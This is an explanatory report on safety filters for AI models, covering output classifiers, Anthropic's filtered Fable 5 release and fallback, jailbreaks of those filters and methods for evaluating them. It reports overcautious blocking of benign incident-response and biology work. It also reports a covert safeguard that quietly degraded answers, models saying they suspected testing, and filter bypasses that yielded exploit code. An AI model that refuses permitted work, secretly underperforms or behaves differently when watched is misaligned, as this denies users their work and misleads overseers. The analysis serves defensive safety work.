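The July 2026 paper *Safe responses matter* tests this idea on two open-weight models that read images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. A harmful request does not always produce a harmful answer, because the model may refuse, or may explain why the act is illegal and discourage the user. An input filter blocks these exchanges anyway. The paper's filter, OutGuard, treats refusals and warnings as harmless and is designed to block only answers that give real help with the harmful request.

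OutGuard reads the model's internal states while the model generates an answer. Only some words in a harmful answer are harmful, so a small classifier on each layer learns which tokens to weight most and combines them into one verdict. Jiayi Li and Kun Zhan of Lanzhou University kept the classifiers that performed well on a validation set and took a majority vote among them. For LLaVA, they kept the classifiers from 18 layers.

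They also tested an existing filter, LoD, both as its developers designed it and after retraining it on OutGuard's examples and labels. That comparison helps separate the effect of judging answers from the effect of OutGuard's design.

| Filter | Harmful answers missed, LLaVA | Harmless answers blocked, LLaVA | Harmful answers missed, Qwen | Harmless answers blocked, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD, original | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
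| LoD, retrained to judge answers | 9.5% | 11.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Retraining accounted for most of the improvement, cutting LoD's false positives by about four-fifths on both models. OutGuard's more elaborate design reduced them further. Part of the gain may come from training on the same kinds of examples as the test, because the original LoD had not been trained on them. On LLaVA, the retrained LoD also missed far more of the harmful answers than the original did.

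The false positive rates of more than 60% include harmful requests that the model refused, because the test counts those refusals as "harmless answers". When an input filter blocks such a request, the test records an error, even though the user would have received a refusal anyway. The benefit to legitimate users is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

The XSTest results are a better guide to that benefit. *Safe responses matter* paired XSTest's harmless questions that resemble harmful ones with generated images, and OutGuard still blocked 58.4% of them on LLaVA and 63.2% on Qwen. The other filters blocked between 70.8% and 100%. Because even OutGuard blocked most of these questions, it would not have helped a toxicologist very much. On other unfamiliar data, OutGuard blocked 20.8% and 25.6% of harmless answers. *Safe responses matter* concludes that OutGuard's success depends partly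 on broad enough training data.

These results also fall well short of what a public service needs. A false positive rate of 6% would interrupt about 600,000 of 10 million daily exchanges. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than this test, so the real rate would probably be lower, but it would have to fall more than a hundredfold to match the Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic's own traffic gives some support for judging answers in context. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production queries, while their version of the older design refused 0.073%. They had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so a looser threshold on that test does not explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the exchange classifier also scores the request alone before the answer begins, and because the two systems protected different models.

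Output filtering prevents less needless blocking for a model that seldom refuses than for a cautious one. OutGuard avoids some needless blocking because LLaVA and Qwen answer many harmful requests with refusals or warnings, which can be released. A model that complies with nearly all such requests produces few of these harmless answers, so output filtering mainly benefits people whose requests only look dangerous, like the Hugging Face team.

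Output filtering does little to help the biologists who still can't use Fable 5, because the answers they need for dual-use research are also dangerous. The developer has to decide whether to give a biologist access based on other factors, such as who they are and where they work.

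## How have developers used filters to release capable models?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has extra filters and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to the partners in its Project Glasswing, a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Both have the same parameters, so any difference in what they do for a user comes from the safeguards around them. Releasing two versions lets Anthropic apply looser filters to users it has vetted, whom a filter couldn't identify from the text alone.

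### What the filters on Fable 5 cover

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). Fable 5 also has the older, narrower weapons filters that Anthropic runs on all its recent frontier models.

Anthropic added the wider biology filter although it had decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its safety policy. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1.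 It added the filter because it found the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and believed that the unfiltered model could still significantly help well-resourced attackers. At launch, the filter stopped almost every biology question, including many harmless ones.

The cybersecurity filters are more selective. In July, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four categories.

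| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filters to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, attacking a client's systems with permission, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
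| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, log analysis, incident response | Allow it |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. As in biology, the blocked requests are probably harmless and form a "safety margin", which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin reduces misses and gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who finds a small gap in the filter will often get only the probably harmless answers in the margin. They would need a better method to reach the dangerous ones.

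The list describes what Anthropic intends, which can differ from what users experience. Incident response is in the benign row, but Fable and Opus models refused much of that work when Hugging Face's staff responded to a real attack that same month.

### How fallback limits the harm

When a filter flags an exchange with Fable 5 in Claude's apps, the request goes to Anthropic's most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app tells the user which model answered. The main API returns a blocked response and a reason by default, but developers can choose to send the request to a weaker model instead.

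Fallback helps an attacker no more than the weaker model would, as long as the filter catches the request. Suppose that both models try to answer every dangerous request. If the filter's miss rate is *m*, the stronger model gives a correct answer with probability *q*₁, and the weaker one does so with probability *q*₂, then:

*risk per request* = *m* × *q*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *q*₂

With a miss rate of 1%, a stronger model that is right 90% of the time and a weaker one that is right 20% of the time, the risk is 20.7%. Blocking flagged requests completely would leave a risk of only 0.9%, so fallback looks far worse. But the weaker model is already on sale, and an attacker who gets nothing from the stronger one can simply ask the weaker one directly. Releasing the stronger model therefore adds only:

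*added risk* = *m* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

This comes to 0.7 percentage points in the example. Legitimate users still get an answer, and attackers gain little that they didn't already have. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the system card, saying that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers detect such work and switch to Opus 4.8.

The limit is only as low as the weaker model's own risk. In CyberDualEval, Opus 4.8 completed more than a fifth of the risky tasks even with its provider's filter in place. The limit rises if the developer switches flagged requests to a newer model. That may be why Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still uses Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests, although it uses the newer Opus 5 for flagged biology requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking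 behavior* (2026) describes both fallbacks.

The calculation also treats each request separately. An attacker working on a longer project could get permitted help from the stronger model, then use the weaker one for the parts the filter would block.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give worse answers to requests about building frontier AI, without notifying users, instead of blocking the requests or switching to another model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes this policy as "tucked away" in the system card.

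The safeguard covered a narrow range of work, such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains a large model across many machines. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore the terms.

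Attackers who see a block know that their attempt has failed and can try something else. Hiding the intervention avoids this, but it also prevents legitimate users from recognising a false positive. A programmer might blame a bad answer on their own question, and a researcher might publish a benchmark score without knowing that a safeguard had lowered it. Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* feared that the policy would hinder academic benchmarking and AI research in the public interest.

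Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". But in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even though they frustrated users.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. By 11 June it had changed the safeguard to an ordinary fallback that notified the user, and had revised the system card. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

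### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

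A reported weakness in the safeguards seems to have prompted the order, though the public explanation comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed the filters and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

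Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it was dangerous. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. On that evidence, *q*₁ and *q*₂ were equal for this task, so the bypass added no risk.

The government could reply that a filter that misses a minor request may also miss a serious one. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although it had said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also argued that no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

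Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that eight other models could give the help it stops Fable 5 from giving. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

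The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
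- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak rates 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

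A scale like this helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It is less useful for judging how dangerous AI models are in absolute terms, because a jailbreak's rating falls as other models improve, even if the attack it enables does just as much damage.

### Fable 5.1 and the models around it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a model that had become better at attacking software and slightly less reliable at refusing. The first row below gives the share of 250 attempts in which each model, with its safeguards off, turned known crashes in an old version of Firefox into a working exploit. The other rows come from single requests in seven languages, sent without the production filters.

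| Measure | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 88.4% | 98.0% | 52.4% |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer, model alone | 3.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| The same, with the standing instructions used on claude.ai | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, model alone | 0.01% | 0% | 0.09% |

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the second row came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would decline the explicit request, then give practical detail about something close to it, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, so 5.3% probably overstates the harm. In longer conversations without the claude.ai instructions, however, Fable 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism. It was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to believe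 users' unproven claims of authorisation. These changes mean that a model this good at writing exploits depends more on its filters.

The cybersecurity filters use the two-stage design that Cunningham's team developed for filtering weapons content. A probe forwards anything related to cybersecurity to the second stage. Anthropic trained the filters mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

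Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking than Fable 5. Its filters still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, partly because Anthropic changed the rules. Anyone can now ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write. The filters continue to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are what companies usually distribute. This helps most defenders, since they normally have their own source code while attackers often have only the compiled version. It does not help defenders who need to check a supplier's product.

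In Anthropic's tests, the filters caught every example of harmful cybersecurity use. The company also found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Since critical is the highest level on its scale, that leaves room for less serious ones. Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1's safeguards:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | More than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with help from a weaker model |
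| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 files with known flaws | Some flaws identified and demonstrated, as the rules allow, but no working exploit |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker seeking answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

In the four successes, Fable 5.1 produced material that the rules allow and the weaker model supplied the critical steps, which shows that limiting each request does not fully limit a project. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little risk. Running a weaker model alone on these four tasks would be a simple way to check, but Anthropic gives no such result. The 74-hour test was also short compared with the roughly 1,740 hours that paid attackers spent on the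 second-generation weapons filters.

Anthropic applies looser filters to Opus 5, which came out in July. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that the new classifiers would fire 85% less often, and notes that the share of tasks flagged on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Measures of resistance to attack barely changed, so he asks why Anthropic could not use the same filters on Fable. The likely reason is that a harmful output the filter misses does more damage when the model is better at the dangerous task.

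The two product lines have since become closer in ability. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 therefore needs strong filters too.

Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. As with the earlier biology revision, it's impossible to tell from the number of blocks alone whether the filters became more accurate or more permissive.

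Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It is a reason not to rely on measured refusal rates alone, because a model may refuse more often when it suspects a test.

### Wider access for approved users

Each filter that Anthropic places on Fable also blocks some legitimate users, who need a way around it. By November 2026, organisations could apply for access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and the Cyber Verification Program for security work. Approval for one subject does not necessarily give access to the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity filters still in place.

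Claude Security takes a different approach by restricting the task. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, but does not give the customer a general assistant with looser filters. This restriction lets Anthropic offer the stronger model more widely. Claude Security runs on Mythos, and all customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it, even if they have not joined the Cyber Verification Program.

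Wider access also requires a way to detect abuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and look for attacks spread over many requests. The company acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks for its customers, some of whom have arrangements under which AI providers store none of their data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls while Anthropic's safeguards still check for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention. The lack of retention probably makes slow or scattered misuse harder to find on their accounts, and Anthropic warns that attackers have stolen business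 customers' login details.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, ties safeguards to a model's measured capability and defines two levels in each domain. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, then released a public version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Approved users can get wider access.

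Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore arrived at similar arrangements, although OpenAI uses one name for its model and Anthropic uses two. Their filters block different requests. In CyberDualEval, neither Astra nor Opus 5.5 would write an attack, but Astra was much more likely to comply with requests to find and explain flaws, which many defenders need. Anthropic moved its own rules in the same direction when it let Fable 5.1 search source code.

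### Models that anyone can download

None of these arrangements works for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't control the computers that run them. RAND, an American research organisation, found in a 2026 study that open-weight models were highly capable and that their safeguards were cheap to remove.

The added risk of releasing Fable depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, which now includes open-weight models as well as Opus 4.8. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval completed about three times as many risky tasks as Opus 4.8 did through its filtered service. For tasks of that difficulty, a miss by Fable's filters therefore helps an attacker less than a comparison with Opus 4.8 would suggest. The filters matter most for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

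Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can also run it without its filters. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for example by theft. Anthropic had no evidence that any state was making this a priority.

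## How should capability, refusal and filtering be weighed together before release?

In 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI proposed that developers publish two kinds of test results for every new model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls them pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations. The first measures what the model can do without safeguards. The second measures how often it helps with dangerous requests with safeguards on, including when someone tries to get around them.

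A model that gives no dangerous help in testing may have good safeguards, or it may not know enough to help. In the second case, the result doesn't show whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor. Good results with the safeguards on also don't show how much harm would follow if someone bypassed them or stole the model's parameters.

Few companies at the time had published both capability results and results with safeguards on. Of the reports that FAR.AI describes, only OpenAI's o1 report included both. Anthropic had published capability results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but no results with the safeguards on, and Google had done the opposite for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for R1.

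### Four models from an earlier generation

FAR.AI tested its proposal on four models that are now obsolete. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated capability from the chemistry questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge. These questions are mild enough not to trigger safety filters. FAR.AI then rewrote them as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. It set the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and stressed that both were arbitrary.

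| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | FAR.AI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Appears safe for hosted release if OpenAI protects the parameters |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | May be safe even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | May be safe even with broader access |

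The two OpenAI models had about the same knowledge of chemistry, so a capability test alone would not have separated them. A compliance test alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini, although o1 would be more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

The groupings in this example depend heavily on the thresholds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five points below the capability threshold, and a threshold of 50% would have put it in the same group as o1. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A developer making a real release decision would need more realistic tasks and a reason for its choice of threshold.

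FAR.AI's second measurement, like any compliance rate measured through a hosted service, also combines the effects of refusal and filtering. If the filter failed, a model that refuses well would still refuse most dangerous requests, but one that had depended on the filter would answer them. A developer who plans to rely on a filter therefore needs three measurements.

### A decision table with three measurements

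The table below splits FAR.AI's second measurement in two. The table applies to one domain at a time, because a model can be dangerous in cybersecurity but harmless in chemistry, and a filter for one subject doesn't cover the other. "High" capability means the model, with its safeguards off, would give attackers substantially more help than they can already get elsewhere.

| Capability | Refusal under attack | Filter | Hosted release | Evidence needed |
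|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong or weak | Any or none | Reasonable | Failure on realistic tasks by a version that doesn't refuse |
| High | Strong | Tested | Reasonable | Attacks on the model alone, on the filter alone and on the whole service |
| High | Strong | None or untested | Reasonable only if the refusals are exceptionally robust | Long tests of the model alone by skilled attackers |
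| High | Weak | Tested | May be reasonable | Filter tests on a version that complies, and a plan for when the filter fails |
| High | Weak | None or untested | Vetted users at most | Checks on users' identity and purpose, and close monitoring |

Most developers already distinguish between low and high capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in 2024 that every company safety policy it had studied used capability thresholds. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) updates that comparison and counts twelve companies with such policies.

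A developer has to be especially careful before placing a model in the first row, because that decision removes the need for any other safeguard. A model can look incapable because it refuses or because it lacks the right tools or instructions. The developer should therefore test a version trained not to refuse, and give it the tools an attacker would have.

The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes a change in how the leading companies justify releasing their models. They used to argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to create biological weapons. From then on, their case for release depended on stopping extremists from misusing the hosted model or obtaining its parameters.

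In the third row, a high refusal rate on plain requests is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report* said in its November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, about 7% of them would succeed. Few models are likely to qualify for public release on refusals alone.

The fourth row is the main case for output filtering. Its entry is "may be reasonable" because a low miss rate alone doesn't justify release. A developer can achieve a low miss rate by blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, so the decision should also account for the false positive rate at the same threshold. The developer must also be able to detect when the filter stops working and stop serving the model until it works again.

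### The same model as a download

If a developer publishes the parameters of a model in the fourth row, the model moves to the last row, because people who download it can run it without the filter.

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, argues for several levels of openness instead of a choice between open and closed. It says developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. A hosted filter can't provide that evidence for a downloadable model. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model might, but the paper version, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), says it is still unclear whether such "unlearning" survives when an attacker retrains the model. It adds that even well-meaning users can disable safeguards by accident, and that current tests often miss this.

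The case for an open-weight release therefore depends mainly on evidence of low capability, and that evidence has to be stronger than for a hosted model. The developer should test the model after further training on the dangerous subject, because anyone who downloads it can do the same training. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap in regulation.

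### Testing the filter on a model that complies

A developer can run 1,000 dangerous requests through its service, see no harmful answers and still know very little about the filter. If the model refused 950 of the requests, the filter had only 50 answers to judge. Suppose it caught all 50. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

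*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a filter blocks all 50 harmful answers that reach it in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If the developer removed the model's refusals so that 900 harmful answers reached the filter, and it blocked them all, that limit would fall to about 0.3%. Showing that the filter misses fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmful answers without a miss.

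The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what the filter will face, but attackers will try to make that assumption false. It therefore gives the minimum testing a developer should do before claiming a low miss rate, and the developer must also test the filter against attacks.

Removing refusals can make the filter's test too easy, because uncensored models tend to state harmful content more openly than models that partly comply. The developer should therefore test the filter on many answers from the version without refusals and on as many answers as attackers can get from the released model.

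Activation probes need extra care because each is fitted to one model's internal states. Training a model not to refuse changes those states, so a probe's results on the altered version may not apply to the released one. To address this, evaluators could have the released model process harmful answers written by the altered version and check whether the probe flags them.

There is little published evidence on what happens when a model becomes more compliant behind an unchanged filter. Some comes from a failed experiment by Ball and Haupt, who trained four small open-weight models to give more openly harmful answers to unsafe requests so that the filter, Llama Guard 2, would catch them more easily. The training seemed to make the models refuse less and write more explicit harmful text, and the filter still missed some of it. The table gives the average harmfulness of what reached the user,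 scored by GPT-4.1, with a blocked answer counting as harmless.

| Model | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A filter with a constant miss rate lets more harmful answers through when more of them reach it, so the filter may have been as accurate as before. But anyone who had approved Gemma's filter based on the first column would have underestimated the harm by more than half once the model complied more often. The models also became less useful, partly because the filter blocked more of their answers.

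### From a test result to a decision

A miss rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses this gap with a worked example of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a successful attack takes. The developer then enters that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the AI system adds to the risk of misuse.

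A simplified calculation shows why effort is a useful measure. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model: 900 would give up within five hours, another 90 within 30 hours, and ten would keep going. Safeguards that take 30 hours to defeat would stop 990 of them. If someone then published a method that took ten minutes, the same safeguards might stop almost nobody. The developer therefore has to keep updating the estimate after release. The estimate also depends heavily on the number and patience of attackers, which nobody knows precisely.

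The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring similar methods, which use safeguard test results to estimate the remaining risk. The estimates account for each safeguard alone, the safeguards together and the security of the surrounding computer systems.

How much a filter reduces risk also depends on other companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's more recent comparison, found that the cost of breaking the safeguards on leading models varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker who fails against one service can try a weaker one. A strong filter still keeps the developer's own model from adding to the risk, but the developer should not assume that the attacker can't get help elsewhere.

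### Better filters or better refusals?

A developer whose model is in the fourth row can improve the filter or train the model to refuse more reliably. If refusal and filtering fail independently, the model's compliance rate and the filter's miss rate multiply, so halving either one halves the risk. The dispute is about which rate is easier to halve, and what happens when one of the two protections is absent.

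The case for filters is strongest for a few severe harms that a developer can describe in advance. Filters are also quicker to update and easier to test separately. For example, Anthropic trained and released a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. In Anthropic's earlier tests against paid attackers, filters stopped far more attacks than refusal training did.

Refusals matter more for harms that no filter has been trained to catch, because a model that refuses well may also decline requests its developer did not anticipate.

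Refusals also work when a fault or a mistake in the serving software turns the filter off. Suppose a filter is off 0.1% of the time. If it misses 5% of dangerous answers when it is on, these faults raise the overall miss rate only to about 5.1%. If it misses just 0.1%, the same faults double the miss rate to about 0.2%. As a filter gets better, these faults account for more of the remaining risk, and the model's own refusals become more valuable as a backup. An attacker who noticed that the filter was off could get many more dangerous answers by sending every request during that time.

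Neither refusals nor filters are much use once someone has stolen the parameters, so a developer worried about theft should put its effort into computer security.

On this evidence, a developer with a capable, compliant model should probably prioritise better filters against weapons and cyberattacks, and rely on better refusals for the much larger range of other harms. The two don't have to draw on the same staff or computing time, and most published advice favours using both. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output, so that one check can catch what another misses.

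GovAI's August 2026 survey covers five practices: filtering the training data, training the model after that, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. The survey treats evaluation as a different kind of practice because its results help developers set the conditions of release and design the other safeguards, then adjust them later. On that view, a developer should measure capability, refusal and filtering before deciding where to invest.

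### Training a model to suit its filter

Boundary Guidance, Ball and Haupt's main proposal, changes the model so that the filter has fewer difficult cases to judge. During training, the model receives a reward for each answer:

reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

*u* is a score for how useful the answer is, and *t* is the filter's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is unsafe. The filter blocks answers when *t* is 0.5 or above, and the second term is the distance between *t* and that threshold. An answer at 0.45 gets only 0.05 from this term, while answers at 0.05 and 0.95 both get 0.45. Training that only penalised blocked answers would favour the answer at 0.45 over the one at 0.95, even though the filter is much more likely to be wrong about the answer at 0.45.

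Ball and Haupt trained four models this way on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. They then scored each model together with Llama Guard 2, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 2.75 |
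| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 2.63 | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness changed little except in the smallest model, and the largest model's slight drop could be due to chance. The results are promising, but they come from one training run per model, and the training answers were at most 96 tokens long, whereas weapons instructions or exploit code would usually be much longer.

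The method needs a reasonably good filter. In a version of the experiment that left out the usefulness score, the helpfulness of Qwen2.5 7B rose slightly with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, from 2.72 to 2.75, but fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the smaller ShieldGemma 2B. The smallest Qwen model, also trained without the usefulness score, learned to refuse nearly everything with Llama Guard 2.

Boundary Guidance may also make the filter harder to replace, because a model trained to avoid one filter's threshold may write answers close to another's. Ball and Haupt leave that question to later work. They also warn that if a filter's scores are confident but wrong for some kind of harm, the training could make the model produce more of it. The distance term rewards a clearly harmful answer as much as a clearly safe one, so a developer should check how the trained model behaves with the filter off before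 relying on the model's refusals as a backup.

### Training a model to give a safer answer

OpenAI's safe-completions method tries to improve the model's own behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in ordinary refusal training. OpenAI's o3 refused an openly suspicious question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but answered in full when the researchers asked for the same information in neutral technical language. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can easily disguise.

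Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that suggests safe alternatives. Each answer then receives a reward:

reward = *h* × *s*

The helpfulness score, *h*, and the safety score, *s*, both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A blunt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with good references might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the safety policy permits.

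Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among the safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing. Answers to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly less safe, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor.

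In a further comparison, GPT-5 Thinking, the first production model with the new training, was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the training.

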